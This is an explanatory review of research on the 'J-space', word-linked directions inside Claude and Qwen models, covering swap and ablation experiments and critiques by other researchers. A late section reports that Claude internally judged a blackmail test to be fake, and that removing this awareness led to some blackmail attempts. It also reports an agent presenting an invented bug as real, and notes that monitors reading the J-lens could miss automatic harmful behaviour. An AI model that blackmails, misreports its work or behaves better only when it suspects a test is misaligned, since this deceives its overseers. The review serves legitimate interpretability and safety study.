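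J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), with t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ(t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t. They then multiply an activation h by this matrix and put the result through the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here "norm" is the final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The formula ranks the whole vocabulary, and the few words at the top are those the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later in the text. Without J_ℓ, the formula is the logit lens.

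Averaging filters out effects that depend on one context. Suppose a push along one direction changes the score of "spider" by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 in three contexts, while a push along another changes it by 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5. The second direction has the larger effect in the first context, but its average effect is 0, compared with 0.5 for the first direction. The procedure gives each word its own direction, called a *J-lens vector*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this is the direction in which a small push raises the word's score fastest on average.

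On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, *J-Space* reports that the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of Gemma 3 4B, then words like "legs" and "claws" in later layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

### The J-space and the swap

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the stream, so we could write any activation as a weighted sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors in each sum, usually at most 25, and no negative weights. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, further vectors typically improved the reconstruction no more than random directions did. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be written as such a sum, and the J-space part of an activation is the member of that set closest to it.

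This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* warns that its share of the variance does not measure its share of the information. For example, the answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit whether it changes the activation a little or a lot.

To test what a word's direction does, the researchers swap the amount of it in an activation with the amount of another word's direction. Suppose that in a stream of three numbers, "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.3, 0.4, 2) then contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 2) that belongs to neither. Swapping the two amounts and keeping the remainder gives the activation (2.3, 2.4, 2), with 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant". In Claude, this kind of change turned the answer about legs from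 8 to 6.

### A passage in Spanish

The most informative experiment uses short passages that never name their own language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task with a Spanish passage, looked for "Spanish" in the J-lens readout, and then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | "Spanish" in the readout | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
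|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Yes | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | Yes | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |

In other questions of the fourth kind, the swap changed the word for hello from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and the currency before the euro from "Peseta" to "Franc". Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. The answers changed with the swap almost every time when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but hardly ever when it had to continue the passage or detect the switch.

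When "Spanish" appears in the readout while the model continues the passage, it shows that the model represents the language, but this pattern is not what keeps the text in Spanish. Ablating the pattern during that task would make it look redundant, even though the model relies on it when someone asks for an author. *J-Space* infers that the model has at least two components or routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one.

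The experiment doesn't show where the model gets the language information it uses to continue the text. The swap affected only the question, so attention could still draw on the passage's Spanish words and on anything the model had computed at their positions. The model might use a second representation of the language at the question's tokens, or it might attend directly to the passage. Either way, it uses the same fact for two purposes through different parts of the trace.

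### A character count that appears on demand

Sometimes the model uses information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continues text with fixed-width lines, it needs some measure of line length to break the next line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give only the first letter of that number.

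When the model continued one such passage, no numbers appeared among the top three words at any position in the prompt, yet the line broke at roughly the right column. When it had to state the length, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When it had to give the first letter of the length written as a word, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at still more positions, although the model never output a number. The researchers then replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties at every position. The stated length became 65 and the letter became "S", but the line break didn't move. The pattern held across eleven passages.

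During continuation, the J-space contained almost nothing to swap, so it is unsurprising that the line break didn't move. The more important result is that the numbers appeared or disappeared depending on the question, even though the passage stayed the same. The first-letter question is the best evidence for this. If a model is about to say "46", a method that looks for directions that promote words should find "46" almost by construction, but that doesn't explain why numbers appear when the answer is a letter.

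The same reservation applies to a related test, in which the model read a passage and either predicted the next word or named that word's part of speech. "Adjective" and its abbreviation appeared at three positions when the model named the part of speech, but "adjective" was also the answer in that case. Neither appeared at any position when the model predicted the next word, although it correctly predicted an adjective.

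### Holding a concept in mind on instruction

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in several layers, though the output didn't mention fruit. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such a request in the prompt, the target words almost never appeared.

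Much of this apparent control may be priming. The concept appeared in the readout nearly as often when the prompt merely mentioned it as when the model was instructed to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. However, the concept appeared much less often when the researchers described it as irrelevant to the task than when they only mentioned it. That difference is harder to attribute to priming, because the word was in the prompt both times.

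### Unspoken steps in an answer

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 prompts that, like the one about the animal that spins webs, require an unspoken step. They swapped the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind and checked whether the model's top answer changed to match. It did in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens ranking in that order, from earlier layers to later ones.

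One possible flaw is that the direction for "spider" may overlap with the direction for "8". Swapping in "ant" would then add a little "6" directly, with no step from animal to legs. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. If overlap explained the effect, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network.

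They also measured how much of the effect depends on the J-space. For 90 prompts, they built a probe direction for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens. The direction for China, for example, was the average activation on prompts that imply China in different ways, minus the average for all the intermediate concepts. They split each direction into its J-space part, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part produced the matching answer in 61 per cent of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they swapped the remainder again but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, success fell to 6 per cent.

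So the larger part of the representation affects these answers mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. Calling that part redundant would be a mistake, because the experiment tested only one kind of task, and the language of the Spanish passage clearly affected the continuation by some route outside the J-space.

Flexible use also requires that different operations can read the same content. Anthropic reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was barely active in the J-lens before the swap. Swaps of number words had the lowest success rate. The model may handle small numbers outside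 the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the directions for the words.

None of these swaps shows that the question caused the model to represent the intermediate concept. Neel Nanda gives a reason for doubt in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. As with the Colosseum, a model looks up facts about a subject before it reaches the question. Many later computations might need such a fact, so storing it in one direction that they can all read is efficient. The model could then use the fact flexibly even if the task had not prompted the lookup. The character count is better evidence that the question caused the representation, because the same text produced numbers in the readout only when the question required them.

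### Which tasks survive without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which of fourteen tasks need the J-space by running Sonnet 4.5 with the ten most active J-lens directions removed at every position, over a range of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

Ablating even the widest range of layers had essentially no effect on five tasks: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Performance on seven others fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. These were decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering multi-step questions, translating, and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same school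 mathematics problems, with and without written working. The model performed much better when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text stored the intermediate results.

Anthropic describes the affected tasks as requiring higher-order thinking, but a difference in how the model answers fits the results almost as well. In the unaffected tasks, the model mostly chooses among options or copies a phrase, while in the affected tasks it has to write its own answer. Trivia questions and multiple-choice knowledge questions both test recall, but only the trivia scores fell. Removing directions that promote words could make it harder for the model to produce the right words, whatever kind of thinking the task requires. Leaving the directions for the most likely next words in place only partly prevents this, because the model may need other words later in its answer.

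Gurnee and colleagues call a task *automatic* if the model can do it without the J-space, an operational definition that they say only partly matches the human sense of the word. Automatic tasks therefore bypass the J-space by definition. The empirical questions are which tasks do so and whether the same tasks also look automatic by some other test. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

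### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues built an experimental version for longer words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. It could change Claude's answer about a composer's nationality by swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", which the standard version can't do. However, it sometimes showed the final answer too early instead of the intermediate steps.

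A ranked list also doesn't show how concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, a reader can't tell which is a property of which. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and nearly all the lists from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. Those layers may hold nothing the model could verbalise, or they may hold such content in a form the averaged Jacobian can't read.

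The most serious safety gap is that a monitor reading only the J-lens would miss harmful behaviour that is automatic, meaning that it runs without the J-space. A harmful behaviour might become automatic if the model has practised it often enough.

### A suspicion and a trained reflection

Two further experiments used the J-space to study safety-relevant behaviour. One was the blackmail test, in which NLA descriptions had already suggested that Opus 4.6 was suspicious without saying so. In Sonnet 4.5, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

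Nanda considers this result confounded, because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what the model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. Deleting the word from its vocabulary would have the same effect. He still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test. After the ablation, the model still refused in most responses, saying that blackmail is wrong.

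The other experiment changed the J-space through training. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on what it should do, and trained it only on its reflections, which drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without interruption on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means admitting the invention and 1 means presenting it as real. It also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more common in the readout. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25.

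This is unusually direct evidence about why a pattern exists, because the researchers controlled the training. Training strengthened the patterns because of their effect on written reflections. It never rewarded an honest progress report, so on Wright's account of function the honesty is a side effect, even though the researchers hoped for it. Nanda likes the method but notes that several theories of how language models work would have predicted its success.

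### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged the Jacobian over only 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak positive effect |
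| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in another language | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Recognising a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but judged a success on inspection |
| Multi-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

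Overlapping directions could also explain the result for multi-step facts. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a component for things French, and those for "China" and "Beijing" share one for things Chinese, swapping the countries moves the activation from Paris towards Beijing even if the model never takes a step from country to capital. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included many such pairs. He doesn't think the overlap explains the results on Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer in the layers between the two.

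The confound could also affect the Spanish passage. If the direction for "French" includes a general association with French things, it would favour "Hugo", "Bonjour" and "Franc" without any reasoning about authors or currencies. A similar overlap between numbers in the sixties and the letter S seems less likely, which is another reason to give the character count more weight.

The planned-rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate on Qwen, which matters because Nanda had found the Claude versions among the hardest results to explain in any other way. He attributes the failure to Qwen being a weaker model or to mistakes in the replication, and either is plausible. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes another failure, on a much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size.

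Nanda's group also found that single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's readout when a sentence was ambiguous, for example after the first line of an unannounced poem. They appeared much less when the prompt explained what kind of text it was. Steering against these tokens made Qwen more likely to miss a pun and praise the nutritional value of a boiled egg instead. If the finding holds up, the J-lens can show when a model starts a particular kind of processing because the input requires it. But ablating the tokens' directions had little effect, steering worked only when applied at several positions, and the steering may simply have damaged the model.

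### The comparison with the brain

The J-space is inspired by *global workspace theory*, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a small shared store that they can all read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a leading version of the theory, compare the J-space with the brain's workspace in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They see close parallels, in that both hold a limited amount of reportable content, which many processes use, and both are separate from routine processing.

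They find other parallels less complete. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace or fades, a sudden transition they call *ignition*. They asked for a test of this, and Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude an input halfway between the embeddings of two countries. In early layers the activation reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it settled close to one country or the other. Capacity is harder to compare. People can hold three or four items in working memory, while the J-space has about 25 active directions, but many of these represent aspects of the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer.

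The main structural difference is that the brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the text the model writes and then rereads, may partly make up for the missing loops.

Their most useful evidence on deliberate processing comes from a test in which Claude sometimes has to avoid the obvious answer. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Then they removed the J-lens direction for "France". Removing it in the later middle layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked, but Claude failed to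 avoid "France" about five times as often. Claude therefore needed the early representation to withhold the word, but not to say it.

In a further, preliminary test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream works like the workspace in the theory, where specialised modules all receive the same broadcast. The researchers consider the evidence strong for the weakest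 claim and suggestive for a single stream. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space content, the rate at which Claude reported an artificially injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. But they chose the heads by their average scores over many J-lens vectors, so each head may relay only part of the J-space.

### Does the method only measure reportability?

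Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model might output, so Hoel regards it as an imprecise measure of reportability. Researchers learn what people are conscious of mainly from what those people report. If a theory equates conscious content with reportable content, its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source and can never conflict. Hoel concludes that such a theory is unfalsifiable and can't support claims that an AI system is conscious.

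This objection has force as an argument about consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience. It is weaker against their functional claim, because their experiments could have found no link between the content a model can report and the other uses of that content. The objection does apply to some of their results, which were close to inevitable. For example, adding a direction that promotes "Rugby" should make the model report rugby as the sport it was thinking of. But there is no obvious reason why a direction that promotes "ant" should produce the answer 6. The test with France is stronger evidence. The direction for "France" raises the chance of that word on average, yet removing it from the earlier layers made the model say "France" more often when it was supposed to avoid the word. If the direction were only a disposition to say "France", removing it would have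 made the model say it less often.

Hoel also criticises the boundaries of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into early layers, a middle workspace, and final layers that prepare the next word. They exclude the final layers even though J-lens content is most reportable there, and they admit that this boundary was somewhat post hoc. Their evidence for three blocks is a chart of how similarly the J-lens vectors are arranged across layers. Hoel cites someone else's analysis of open models, in which the blocks aren't clearly visible, though he is careful not to rely heavily on it. Nanda found blocks in Qwen, but they were less distinct, and the middle one seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. Gurnee and colleagues say that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers made it look sharper than it is.

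Unclear boundaries count against calling the J-space a single workspace, but they matter less for the distinction between deliberate and automatic processing, because the swaps only have to work in some range of layers. Current evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Claude holds some intermediate content in directions tied to words, and that several operations can use it. Claude probably also loads such content when a question requires it, but the evidence for this is mainly the eleven passages with character counts. Nanda's list of replicated experiments includes neither those passages nor the ones in Spanish. Both experiments need little more than a J-lens and some short texts, so other researchers could repeat them on any open model that can do the tasks.
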